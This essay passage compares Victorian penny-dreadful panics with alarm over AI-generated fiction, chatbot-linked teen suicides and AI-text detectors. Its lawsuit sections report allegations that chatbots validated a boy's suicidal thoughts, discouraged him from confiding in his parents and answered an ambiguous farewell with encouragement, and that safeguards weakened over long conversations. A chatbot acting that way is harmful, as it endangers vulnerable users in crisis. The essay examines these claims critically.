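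The problem has since become routine. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) counts 14,805 submissions to the magazine in 2025, an average of 1,233 a month and about 130 a month more than in 2024. The total excludes AI-generated stories that led to bans but includes those that Clarke merely suspected, which also rose by about 130 a month and so accounted for more or less the entire increase. He rejects suspect stories and flags their authors for closer attention next time. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, add that nobody knows how long the magazine will be able to tell AI-generated stories from human ones.

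Some editors are less worried. In *AI isn't killing literature*, James Machell, who works for *Utopia Science Fiction Magazine*, reports that one of its fiction editors stopped trying to spot AI and judged stories on quality alone, since the generated ones were never good enough to buy. Machell argues that the flood of generated stories only means some extra rejections for editors.

Bona Books unwittingly bought more than one AI-generated story for an anthology, even though its editors judged submissions on quality. The editors loved the premise of one, about a woman who builds a machine from scrap to destroy her colonial oppressors. They noticed only on closer reading that the heroine had no inner life and that important scenes carried little weight. Swan Tower's *Fast Fiction and Avoiding AI*, a novelist's blog post about the case, compares such work with dime novels, which also relied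 on exciting ideas and were roughly executed. The post partly blames Amazon, whose rankings rewarded authors for publishing quickly even before ChatGPT existed.

Amazon now limits how many books an author may upload in a day. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) cite a newspaper report from September 2023 that put the limit at three, which allows more than a thousand titles a year. At that rate, an author could upload 58 novels, the number G. W. M. Reynolds wrote over three decades, in twenty days.

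A magazine can also object to AI-generated fiction that it never received. In December 2026 *Clarkesworld* complained that *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, had knowingly published an AI-generated story. In a statement quoted in *GenAI is like a magnet for poor decision-making* (Felapton, 2026), the magazine called this the journal's own problem, but objected to a generated biography of the story's supposed author that mentioned *Clarkesworld* and two other magazines. This complaint is about false association and does not depend on the quality of the story.

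### Are the stories any good?

The largest comparison of human and AI-generated stories is *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. *StoryScope* used an AI model to work out a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave every prompt to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The models produced 51,336 new stories, which averaged nearly 5,000 words.

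Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered 304 questions about each story, human or AI-generated, such as how often the story jumps in time and whether the narrator comments on the theme. The researchers trained a program to tell human stories from AI-generated ones using only the answers about plot, character and structure, not those about style. It scored 93.2 on a scale that penalises both false alarms and misses, where 100 is perfect.

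Narrators explained the theme outright in 77 per cent of the AI-generated stories and 52 per cent of the human ones. There were no subplots in 79 per cent of the AI-generated stories, against 57 per cent of the human ones. The AI-generated stories also conveyed feelings more often through physical sensations such as tight chests and cold sweats. Of the six versions written to each prompt, the human one was the most unusual 58 per cent of the time, compared with the 17 per cent expected by chance.

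The technology news site 404 Media covered the study under the headline "AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad", but the study measured how the AI and human stories differed, without asking readers which they enjoyed. Unusual stories are not necessarily better. *The Wild Boys of London* might have scored high for untidiness because its hero vanishes and the story moves abruptly to Australia. The comparison also favored the human stories, which came from published anthologies and included work by Stephen King and Joyce Carol Oates.

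Readers sometimes prefer AI-generated writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, a study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cited by Russell and colleagues, found this preference for text from models with additional training on literary works. According to Russell and colleagues, detectors caught 97 per cent of a model's creative writing before it was trained to imitate human style, and 3 per cent afterwards. The tidy, moralising story may therefore be a chatbot's default output, and a determined user may be able to get something better.

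Reimers and Waldfogel sampled more than 330,000 of the ten million ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025, then ran previews of about 48,000 of them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. The share containing detected AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to over 60 per cent during 2025.

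Most of these books had few readers. Allowing for subject and release date, they received about 61 per cent fewer customer ratings than books without detected AI text. Their average rating was also lower, at 4.22 stars compared with 4.46. Much of the gap arose because inexperienced authors and those whose earlier books had sold poorly were more likely to adopt AI. When the economists compared books by the same author, only a little over a third of the gap remained.

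Readers still gained something from the increase in books. It produced more moderately popular books, though the 200 most popular in each category and month were no more popular than before. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond the price they pay, by about 7 per cent in 2025. In a later version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they call the gain modest.

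The new title also replaces "quality" with "usage". The earlier version defined quality as whatever leads people to buy a book. That definition would place the penny dreadful among the best fiction of its age, and Hitchman would never have accepted it.

### Income and copying

Complaints about taste have changed little since 1890, but publishers of cheap Victorian fiction had to pay people to write it. In March 1863 The Spectator reported that one writer for a penny journal was said to earn £25 a week for three or four pages. That came to £1,300 over the 52 numbers of a long serial, and the magazine doubted that any other kind of writing offered such good and certain prospects. Brett paid his authors fifty shillings an instalment, a tenth as much, but every additional serial still meant wages for somebody. An AI-generated novel can be produced without paying a writer, and it may take sales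 from the writers who remain.

Researchers can test whether AI-generated fiction does take sales from other books. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the full text of 14,419 self-published novels through Pangram, an AI-text detector, and matched the novels to Amazon sales records. The novels came out between January 2023 and March 2026, and none disclosed whether it contained AI-generated text.

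| Text detected as AI-generated | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The last group's share of sales was smaller than its share of titles, though the gap was much narrower than the one for AI-generated music on Deezer. Its share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful book in the group brought in $643,000. At the other extreme, the study mentions a romance author who reportedly released more than 200 titles in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies. That is roughly 250 copies a title, too few to have kept a penny weekly in business.

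These percentages depend on the detector and on what counts as an AI book. Reimers and Waldfogel counted any detected AI text in a 1,000-word preview and included non-fiction, which helps explain why their figure for 2025 is so much higher. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. Pangram's error rates in its own validation were well below one per cent, but a detector that performs well on ordinary chatbot prose can still miss a skilful imitation.

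Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19-fold over the period, while revenue grew only ninefold. Both multiples are large partly because the sample starts with the first books released in January 2023. Their comparison of each book's earnings up to 90 days after release is more informative. Average revenue was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023 in six of eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven of eight, so weak AI-generated titles cannot fully explain the decline.

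The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and was least common. The average for books without AI text in that genre rose by 35 per cent. This pattern is what one would expect if AI books were taking income from human authors. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't prove they were, because genres differ in many other ways and readers' tastes change.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who were active before 2023 have since released more books, and that their output without AI has held steady. This is compatible with falling incomes, since novelists can go on publishing for some time while earning less from each book. A fall in income may also reduce output only years later, when fewer people can afford to start writing.

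Copying has a Victorian precedent as well. Edward Lloyd's *Penny Pickwick* imitated Dickens, and Lloyd had to pay someone to write it. AI companies copy huge numbers of books to train models, which can then produce competing books for anyone who asks. Authors have sued over this in the United States, where the companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weighing that defence consider, among other things, how the copying affects the market for the original.

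In one such case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria suggested that "market dilution", the crowding out of human work by large numbers of generated substitutes, could decide the case, but noted that the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include a copyright scholar, designed their study with that question in mind.

They also looked for traces of older books in the new ones by counting expressions of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such expressions made up 45 per cent of the text in the fifty highest-earning novels with substantial AI text, 38 per cent in the fifty highest-earning with none, and 19 per cent in a sample of novels that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes.

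Popular fiction evidently reuses much of its language, whoever writes it. The measure shows overlap with earlier books in general but cannot establish that a model copied any particular one. The lawsuits depend on the copying done in training, because competition alone does not infringe copyright.

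## How one shocking death came to stand for a whole medium

The second expectation drawn from Cohen is that a few extreme cases will come to stand for a whole medium. A killing by a child or a child's suicide usually reaches the front page, while complaints about slop and lost income seldom do. For the penny dreadful, one of the best-documented cases is a murder in east London in the summer of 1895.

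### The murder at Plaistow

Early on Monday 8 July 1895, thirteen-year-old Robert Coombes stabbed his mother, Emily, to death in her bed at 35 Cave Road, Plaistow. His father, a ship's steward, was away at sea. Robert and his twelve-year-old brother, Nathaniel, told neighbours that she was visiting family in Liverpool, and for nine days they lived in the house with her body. They watched cricket at Lord's, went fishing at Southend and got John Fox, an unemployed dockworker, to stay with them and help them raise money. *The Wicked Boy, by Kate Summerscale* (Betts, 2016), a review of a book about the case, describes how a milkman noticed the smell and the flies and alerted the boys' aunt, who barged in.

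Robert confessed at once. He and his brother Nathaniel had agreed on a signal, and Literary Hub's *I Think I Will Get Hung, but I Don’t Care* quotes him as saying "that was when I done it, when Nattie coughed". He told a constable that their mother had beaten Nathaniel for stealing food and was going to beat Robert too.

Little about the household suggested a murder. According to Neff's *A Forgotten Case of Matricide*, the family went to church every week and kept literary magazines and musical instruments in a modest, tidy house. Robert had finished elementary school, played the mandolin and read a great deal. Like many boys his age, he also collected penny dreadfuls.

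### Books in the back parlour

Inspector George Gilbert, who searched the house, told the Old Bailey that he had found books, "apparently sensational stories", in the back parlour. His "apparently" suggests that he hadn't read them. The *Publisher's Circular* doesn't seem to have looked inside them either. In an article that The Victorian Web quotes, it noted that several specimens had been in evidence and that "the titles (to go no farther)" suggested dark and ruthless deeds.

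The inquest jury had already returned a verdict of wilful murder and added a rider, a recommendation with no legal force, asking Parliament to stop the sale of "inflammable and shocking literature". The jurors believed that such reading led to "many a dreadful crime".

At the trial in September, Robert's father denied that his son read anything of the kind. He said the books in the house were good ones, such as the *Strand Magazine*. But in July he had told a New York reporter that Robert became wholly absorbed in any horrible murder he read about, and would then read everything similar he could find. Mercier (1896), in *Medico-Legal Cases*, a report for a psychiatric journal, also mentions evidence that the boy was fond of sensational books and took great interest in criminal trials.

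Robert's interest in real murders complicates the case against the serials, because he would have read about them in newspapers. A year earlier, he had gone to see James Canham Read, a notorious murderer, after Read's arrest, according to *Suspicious Identities in the Victorian Age*, a scholarly article on the case.

The best evidence against the serials was Nathaniel's testimony that Robert had talked of killing their mother and getting away "to some island". *Suspicious Identities in the Victorian Age* traces this ambition to the stories the boys read, and compares Robert's plans with the adventures of Jack Wright, a serial hero who sails the world with two companions in search of treasure. The resemblance is real but not very specific. Jack Wright does not kill his mother in order to leave, and a boy could also get the idea of running away to an island from *Robinson Crusoe*.

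The defence brought up the serials because anything that might unbalance a disturbed boy supported a plea of insanity. In Jack the Ripper Tour's account of the trial, Robert's barrister argued that "pernicious literature" would be very bad for a boy in his mental state. The judge remarked that it would have a bad effect on any boy, which made Robert an example of a wider danger. The barrister, who needed Robert to be unusual, answered that it would be worse for a boy who was already ill.

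### The medical evidence

The doctors said much more about Robert's brain and state of mind than about his reading. The family doctor had treated him for "cerebral irritation" and described irresistible impulses to run away. George Walker, the medical officer of Holloway Prison, had observed him for two months and found scars near his temples, probably from the instruments used at his birth. Walker thought they must have put pressure on the brain. Robert told him that voices at night had urged him to kill his mother, and that he was afraid she would kill Nathaniel, whom she had threatened with a hatchet. Nathaniel described her as very kind, but also said she had beaten him several times.

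Walker diagnosed homicidal mania. According to *Diagnosing Homicidal Mania* (Eigen, 2010), this was the first time an Old Bailey jury had faced a diagnosis of insanity with homicide in its name. Walker said that the condition might produce either a sudden attack or a carefully planned one, and under cross-examination he insisted that a boy suffering from it could choose a knife, bargain for it and buy it. A diagnosis that fits both sudden and planned attacks is hard to disprove, and this one explained the murder little better than the serials did.

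However, Betts finds from the testimony, press reports and medical journals that experts at the time attributed Robert's state of mind to his injury at birth and a temperament inherited from his mother, rather than to penny dreadfuls. She also objects to Summerscale's more psychoanalytic reading because nobody offered it at the time.

The jury first found Robert guilty and recommended mercy because of his youth. The judge sent the jurors back to decide whether he was insane, and on 17 September they found him guilty but insane. He spent seventeen years in Broadmoor, a criminal lunatic asylum, then emigrated to Australia. He won the Military Medal as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War and later took in a local boy whose father had beaten him.

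### What the newspapers made of it

In July the Spectator concluded that the boys had killed their mother "for a whim", and did not mention books. In September it complained that the jury had failed in its duty and that Robert should have been condemned to death, even if the authorities then reprieved him. It again did not discuss his reading.

Other papers were less restrained. The *News of the World* called the case "the most dreadful murder of the century". The *Illustrated Police News*, which filled its front page with drawings of crimes, pictured Robert standing over his mother with a weapon in each hand and his eyes bulging. It also described both brothers as "greedy devourers of sensational literature" whose reading had been corrupting them for months. The paper exaggerated the part that reading had played in the killing, an example of Cohen's first process.

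*Lloyd's Weekly Newspaper* commented that "like most young criminals he was a reader of the worst fiction", although Edward Lloyd had founded the paper while he was still publishing penny bloods. The comment proves very little, because penny fiction was so popular that most young criminals had probably read it, as had most young messengers and choirboys.

Prediction, the second of Cohen's processes, had begun before the murder. On 8 June 1895, a month before Emily Coombes died, New Zealand's *Evening Post* reported that "hundreds of cases of juvenile depravity" had been traced to penny novelettes. Journalists therefore had an explanation ready for the next young murderer, and the inquest jury assumed in its rider that there would be more. Yet *The Spectator* called the murder of a parent by a child "an almost unknown offence", and doubted that even a penny theatre's re-enactment of the Plaistow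 killing would lead to others.

By August the crime was becoming a symbol. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Irish member J. F. Hogan asked the Home Secretary about "recent tragedies" and the coroners' juries that had blamed cheap literature for them. Hogan did not name Coombes, whose trial was still a month away. The Home Secretary called the literature an undoubted evil but said inquiries in 1888 had shown that it was difficult to connect directly with juvenile crime.

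The following June the *Dundee Courier* reported the suicide of a fourteen-year-old errand boy in London and blamed "penny horribles". The headline, as The Victorian Web gives it, was "The Effects of Reading Penny Dreadfuls", which gave the supposed cause but didn't mention the death. Juries sometimes blamed the stories too. *Suspicious Identities in the Victorian Age* mentions an 1892 case in which a child's suicide was attributed to temporary insanity brought on by reading them. Suicide was then a crime, so a finding of insanity could spare a family some shame, and juries may have welcomed any plausible reason for one.

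A few writers challenged this reasoning. In *Penny Dreadfuls and Matricide*, part of an essay for *The Speaker*, the critic Arthur Quiller-Couch mocked people who concluded that penny dreadfuls had caused "a half-witted boy" who read them to kill his mother. He had read many of the serials and reported, in a passage reprinted in Pirate Library's *The Ghastly Influence of Bad Literature on the Weak Mind*, that they were "rather ostentatiously on the side of virtue" and less bloody than many of the five-shilling adventure stories bought for middle-class boys.

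The case remained a convenient example long afterwards. The Victorian Web lists Quiller-Couch's essay among publications that gave examples of boys whom penny dreadfuls had led into crime, although he was ridiculing the idea.

### A film that nobody had watched

The case for blaming the serials for the Coombes killing was weak, but Robert did at least own them. A century later, newspapers blamed a film for a murder even though the killers had apparently never seen it.

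In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys led two-year-old James Bulger away from a shopping centre near Liverpool and killed him. Cohen notes that very few children kill other children and that the number was not increasing. But long before the trial, the murder had become a symbol of everything people thought was wrong with Britain, including absent fathers, failing families and violent videos. *The Sun* called for a crusade to rescue "a sick society".

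At the end of the trial in November, the judge said he suspected that violent videos "may in part be an explanation". Cohen calls this a throwaway remark, but it soon turned into a report that the last video rented by one boy's father was *Child's Play 3*, a horror film about a murderous doll. The *Daily Mail* found "chilling parallels" with the murder and wrote that the two boys "may" have watched the film. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burned its copies of *Child's Play*.

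Four months later, a senior police inspector on Merseyside disclosed that checks on the boys' homes and the rental records showed that neither *Child's Play* nor anything like it had been viewed. The parallels had therefore come from journalists who knew the film's plot and the facts of the crime, and could compare them without establishing that the boys had seen any such film.

The judges in both trials commented cautiously, but each comment helped turn a single case into a general warning. Cohen thinks this is characteristic of moral panics, in which people treat an untypical case as part of a broad category such as juvenile violence. He says they base their theory on too few cases and then apply the remedy too widely.

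That criticism does not rule out every claim linking a medium to a death, but it suggests three simple checks. These are whether the person had encountered the material, what it contained, and whether the person would have acted differently without it. The *Child's Play* story failed the first check. The Coombes story passed the first, but the second was uncertain because so few people bothered to read the serials, and there was almost no evidence on the third.

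### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first chatbot case to attract comparable attention began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a federal court in Florida. Her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of conversations on Character.AI, the company's app for talking to invented characters. He had become especially attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the technology.

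She alleged in her complaint that the company had designed the characters to seem human, had let them have sexual and romantic conversations with a child, and had failed to protect him when he talked about suicide. The company denied responsibility and pointed to safety measures it had introduced. It also told reporters that Setzer had rewritten some of the characters' replies to make them explicit, which the app allowed users to do.

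The published extracts from the conversations are disturbing, but they need interpretation. At one point the character told Setzer it would not let him hurt himself. In their last exchange, he wrote that he was coming home to the character, which urged him to do so. His mother's lawyers presented this as encouragement to die, but someone who didn't know what happened next might read it as ordinary romantic role-play. That ambiguity doesn't clear the company, since Setzer had already mentioned suicide and a careful human listener might well have remembered it.

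Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment barred claims over allegedly harmful speech, citing earlier decisions that rejected suits blaming songs and games for suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she allowed the product defect claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

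In January 2026 the parties and several other families who had sued told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the conversations had contributed to Setzer's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. Their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide in April. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn and gradually begun confiding in it. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, unlike Character.AI, but Adam had come to use it in much the same way.

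Adam's family alleged in their complaint that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in them and answered questions it should have refused. They said that Adam had mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody had intervened and the conversations had continued. In an amended complaint, they added that OpenAI had weakened its rules on such conversations in the year before he died.

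OpenAI denied causing his death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public has not been able to compare them with the family's quotations.

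Both sides' figures could be correct. A count of how often ChatGPT mentioned suicide would include replies that urged Adam to call a crisis line and any that made matters worse. A hundred sensible warnings might do little good if they were scattered among thousands of messages that offered sympathy without interrupting him. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This supports the family's account more than a resemblance between a film and a crime supports the case for blaming a film, though it does not show what happened to Adam.

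### From two boys to every chatbot

The coverage soon moved beyond the two companies. The *New York Times* introduced the Setzer case with a headline about whether AI could be blamed for a teenager's suicide, as if AI were a single thing. In September 2025 Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on the harm of AI chatbots in general. Two months later, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

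Cohen describes a similar change in the reporting of American school shootings. In his view, panic depended less on the number of cases than on a shift from asking how a shooting could happen in a particular place to believing that one could happen anywhere. When eighteen-year-old Leah Betts died after taking ecstasy in 1995, the message to parents was that it could be their child. Much of the coverage of Setzer and Raine carried the same message, and the two boys fit it well because each had a family that cared about him and had not known what he was typing.

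A growing number of lawsuits is better evidence than a single case, but it is still poor evidence of how common the harm is. Families sue after something terrible has happened, and those who hear about one suit are more likely to look through a dead child's phone and file their own. Lawsuits also leave out the people who found a chatbot helpful on a bad night.

### What a conversation log can show

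The records in the chatbot cases nevertheless differ in kind from the serials in the Coombes parlour. Every buyer of a serial got the same words. Popular titles sold tens of thousands of copies, so if one of them had a strong tendency to make boys kill their mothers, there should have been more than one notorious case. A defender of the Plaistow jury could reply, as Robert's barrister argued, that the story was harmful only to a reader who was already ill. Nothing in the back parlour could settle that, because the serials did not show which pages Robert had read, when he read them or what he thought of them.

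Thousands of other readers don't see a chatbot's replies to one user, so that simple comparison isn't available. But the log contains nearly all the evidence that was missing in 1895. It shows that the conversation took place and what each side wrote, usually with the date and time. An investigator can see whether a boy mentioned suicide before the chatbot did, whether he talked of telling a parent, and whether the next reply encouraged or discouraged him. The company can also check how the same version of its software answered other people in similar distress.

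Even a complete log has limits. A chatbot responds to what the user types, so a boy who is already desperate will tend to produce a dark conversation whether or not it makes him worse. The log omits most of what happened at school and at home, and anything he decided not to type. It also cannot show what he would have done that evening if the app had not existed. Expert witnesses can only offer an opinion on this, much as George Walker did at the Old Bailey.

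A court does not need to find that a chatbot was the only cause. In a California negligence case, it usually asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so a defendant can be liable even if the person was already ill. The log also bears on whether OpenAI could have known that the user was in danger. If the Raines' figures are right, its systems flagged that danger 377 times. The publisher of a penny serial had no way of knowing this about a particular reader, so the question never arose with print.

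## Who raised the alarm and who was blamed

Victorian critics blamed both the publishers of penny dreadfuls and the boys who read them. The third expectation drawn from Cohen is that established figures will unite against a weak enemy. Testing it means asking who complained, what they stood to gain and who suffered as a result.

### A question in the Commons

On 15 June 1868, J. G. Hubbard, a former governor of the Bank of England, asked the Home Secretary about "the lamentable amount of juvenile criminality". In *Victorian Video Nasties*, Springhall identifies him as a Conservative MP who later became Lord Addington. Hubbard attributed much of the crime to cheap publications and theatrical shows that "corrupt the children of the lower classes", and wanted to know what the government would do about them.

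The Home Secretary, Gathorne Hardy, belonged to the same party and did not defend the serials. According to Hansard, both Hubbard and the police had given him samples. Hardy thought them very bad but "merely sensational", so the police could not seize them under Lord Campbell's Act, the 1857 law against obscene publications. He was more sceptical of the complaints about the shows. His informants had told him that these were greatly exaggerated, and police who had visited some of the "penny gaffs", the cheapest theatres, had found nothing immoral in the performances themselves.

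Members kept raising the subject. In 1882, according to Hansard, one cited evidence to a House of Lords committee that juvenile vice was increasing to an "appalling extent", especially in London. He complained about immoral manuals as well as cheap stories. In 1895, J. F. Hogan suggested supervising powers like those that officials already used to censor plays. The Home Secretary replied, in Hansard's report, that he had no authority to set up such a censorship and that the difficulties of legislating were "almost prohibitive". For nearly thirty years, then, ministers shared the campaigners' low opinion of the serials but were less confident that the state could suppress them.

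### The publisher and the boy

Some of the campaigners had a commercial interest. James Greenwood, a journalist who became famous in 1866 for spending a night in a workhouse disguised as a pauper, attacked the promoters of "gallows literature" in *The Seven Curses of London* (1869). He also wrote adventure stories for boys, so he was condemning a cheaper branch of his own trade. Religious publishers were in a similar position, since they later brought out rival magazines. A commercial interest doesn't make their complaints false, and Greenwood knew the poor districts of London far better than most people who wrote about them.

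Greenwood blamed the back-street publisher, as Hitchman did twenty years later. But a publisher could defend himself in print, as Edwin Brett did in *Boys of England*, or leave the trade for newspapers, as Edward Lloyd did.

The boys had no such opportunities. They had no vote and no newspaper, and most of what survives of their opinions comes from police witnesses, magistrates and societies for reforming them. In Hubbard's question they were both victims, corrupted by the serials, and criminals from whom everyone else needed protection. Magistrates could do very little to a publisher whose serials were legal, but they could imprison a boy for theft and then remark on what he had been reading. The boys fit Cohen's description of a suitable enemy much better than the publishers do.

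Hubbard made the class element explicit by referring to "the lower classes". Middle-class boys also read about pirates and bloodshed, in books that cost five shillings, but few people raised those books with the Home Secretary. The timing may also matter. Ten months earlier, Parliament had given the vote to many working men in the towns, which made their sons' reading a question about future voters, although Hubbard did not put it that way.

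Class explains only part of the alarm. The inquest jury that asked for a ban after the Coombes murder came from the Plaistow area, and its members were more likely to be shopkeepers and tradesmen than gentlemen. Working-class parents could also have their own reasons to dislike a story that taught housebreaking. Still, the complaints in Parliament and the press were nearly always about other people's children.

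### What British novelists fear

Writers have led much of the alarm about AI-generated fiction, while bereaved parents have led the alarm about chatbots. Unlike Hubbard, the writers are complaining about competition with their own work.

The best evidence of their views is Clementine Collett's survey, described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. Between February and May 2025 she questioned 258 published novelists, nine-tenths of them with traditional publishers, along with 32 literary agents and 42 people who worked in fiction publishing.

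| Novelists who... | Share |
|---|---|
| think AI likely to replace their work entirely | 51% |
| say AI companies have trained models on their books without permission or payment | 59% |
| say AI has already reduced their income | 39% |
| expect it to reduce their income in future | 85% |
| use AI somewhere in their own writing process | 33% |

The 39 per cent may have lost income from other work rather than from selling fewer novels. Many novelists live partly on copywriting and translation, and Collett said that this work was drying up rapidly. The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022, so even a small loss could make someone stop writing. The survey relied on novelists' own accounts of why their income fell, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to answer a survey about it. The survey ended almost a year before AI authorship became front-page news.

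Among the novelists, 97 per cent were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, but only 43 per cent felt as strongly about AI editing and 30 per cent about using it to look up facts. Of everyone surveyed, 80 per cent thought AI offered benefits to parts of society, and two-thirds considered romance authors extremely threatened.

Collett's respondents mostly wanted AI companies to ask permission and pay for the books they used, whereas Victorian campaigners never asked Brett for a share of the proceeds. Eighty-six per cent of all respondents thought AI firms should have to ask before using a book, and about half the novelists wanted a writers' union or similar body to negotiate licences for everyone.

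### Shy Girl

The best-known accusation of AI authorship was made against Mia Ballard, a Californian who self-published *Shy Girl* in February 2025. The novel, about a man who holds a woman captive and forces her to live as his pet, found an audience among horror fans. Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, released it in Britain that autumn and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

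By then readers were complaining about nonsensical metaphors and repetitive phrasing. The New York Times' *AI Is Writing Fiction* (2026) reports that Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, ran the full text through his company's detector in January 2026 and announced that it was 78 per cent AI-generated. A two-and-a-half-hour video essay on the same theme had 1.2 million views by March.

Hachette said nothing publicly until 19 March, when the *Times* presented its evidence. The newspaper had put passages through several AI detectors and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and frequent groups of three. Hachette then cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one, after what its spokeswoman called a lengthy and thorough analysis.

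Ballard told the *Times* that she had not used AI to write the book, but that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had. She also said she was taking legal action. The publishing commentator Friedman points out that Ballard's account concedes that AI had a role. Pangram's figure and her account could therefore both be correct, because a detector cannot identify who added the AI-generated text. Her reputation depended on who had added it, which drafts and correspondence might show.

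In *The Shy Girl AI Scandal Is Way Worse*, The Drey Dossier, a fierce critic of the case against Ballard, traced how the story reached the newspaper. Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, first heard about the book from a sales employee at Pangram. Spero's scan appears to have used a copy from a piracy site. McIlroy later obtained another file, which Pangram scored at 78.4 per cent, but he could not say which retailer it came from.

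The piracy is embarrassing but doesn't discredit the result, since a pirated copy of a novel usually contains the same words as a legitimate one. The second score adds little, because the same detector produced it, possibly from the same text. The complaint about fairness is stronger. McIlroy and the *Times* had worked on the story for five weeks, but Ballard told the blog that the newspaper first contacted her on the day it published. In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, McIlroy (2026) called the article a big win for the *Times* and a sad loss for the author.

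Hachette may have acted more for commercial reasons than moral ones. The researcher Rachel Noorda argued this in Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026), noting that the company became concerned once readers and reviewers began to object. AI-generated text also has no copyright protection in the United States, so a publisher might pay for a novel that anyone could copy.

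### More accusations

Publishers and prize committees soon faced other cases. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) recounts the case of Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas who lost a two-book deal, reportedly worth $2.4 million, in July 2026. His agents withdrew his crime novel because they could no longer substantiate what he had told them about AI, and indicated that parts of his account had changed. Falade said the book was his own and that he had time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages to prove it.

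In September an anonymous account on X posted results from the AI detector Pangram for *C'était ça ou mourir*, a prize-winning novel by Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-born writer in Quebec. According to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026), Pangram had labelled the whole book AI-generated, while Orélien said he had drafted it in 2019. Entangled Text sells AI writing software, so it has an interest in such disputes. Its *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that by October he had stopped compiling evidence of his authorship. He was also accused of plagiarism, so his removal from the Goncourt list is weak evidence of how much a detector result alone can affect a career.

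Weeks later the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for a short story. Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI*, reports that Pangram classified the whole story as AI-generated except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and objected to the suggestion that a change in his style counted against him. The organisers began a review and did not withdraw the prize.

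In November the agent Sara O'Keefe withdrew *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel by Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, after a British publisher ran it through Pangram. Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) reports that a two-book German deal was among those being cancelled. Mertens says she wrote the romance herself and has eleven drafts.

Established writers have had more room to explain themselves. Mostly About Stories' *Is Flourishing Forestalled?*, a blog post about AI and fiction, recalls that the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk spoke of asking ChatGPT how to develop an idea "beautifully". After an outcry, she said she had used it only for research. She could withstand the criticism more easily than someone with an unpublished first novel.

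### How often detectors are wrong

Edward Tian, a Princeton student, created the first popular detector, GPTZero. Authors Alliance's *Proving Humanity* (2026) dates it to January 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Early detectors were unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its own that summer because of low accuracy. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers and found that, on average, they wrongly flagged 61 per cent as AI-generated. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary in their second language tend to write more predictably.

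Turnitin, which sells detection software to schools, acknowledged in 2023 that its software wrongly flagged 4 per cent of human-written sentences. At that rate, an honest student's hundred-sentence essay would have about four sentences flagged. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* quotes the company's advice that its results should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

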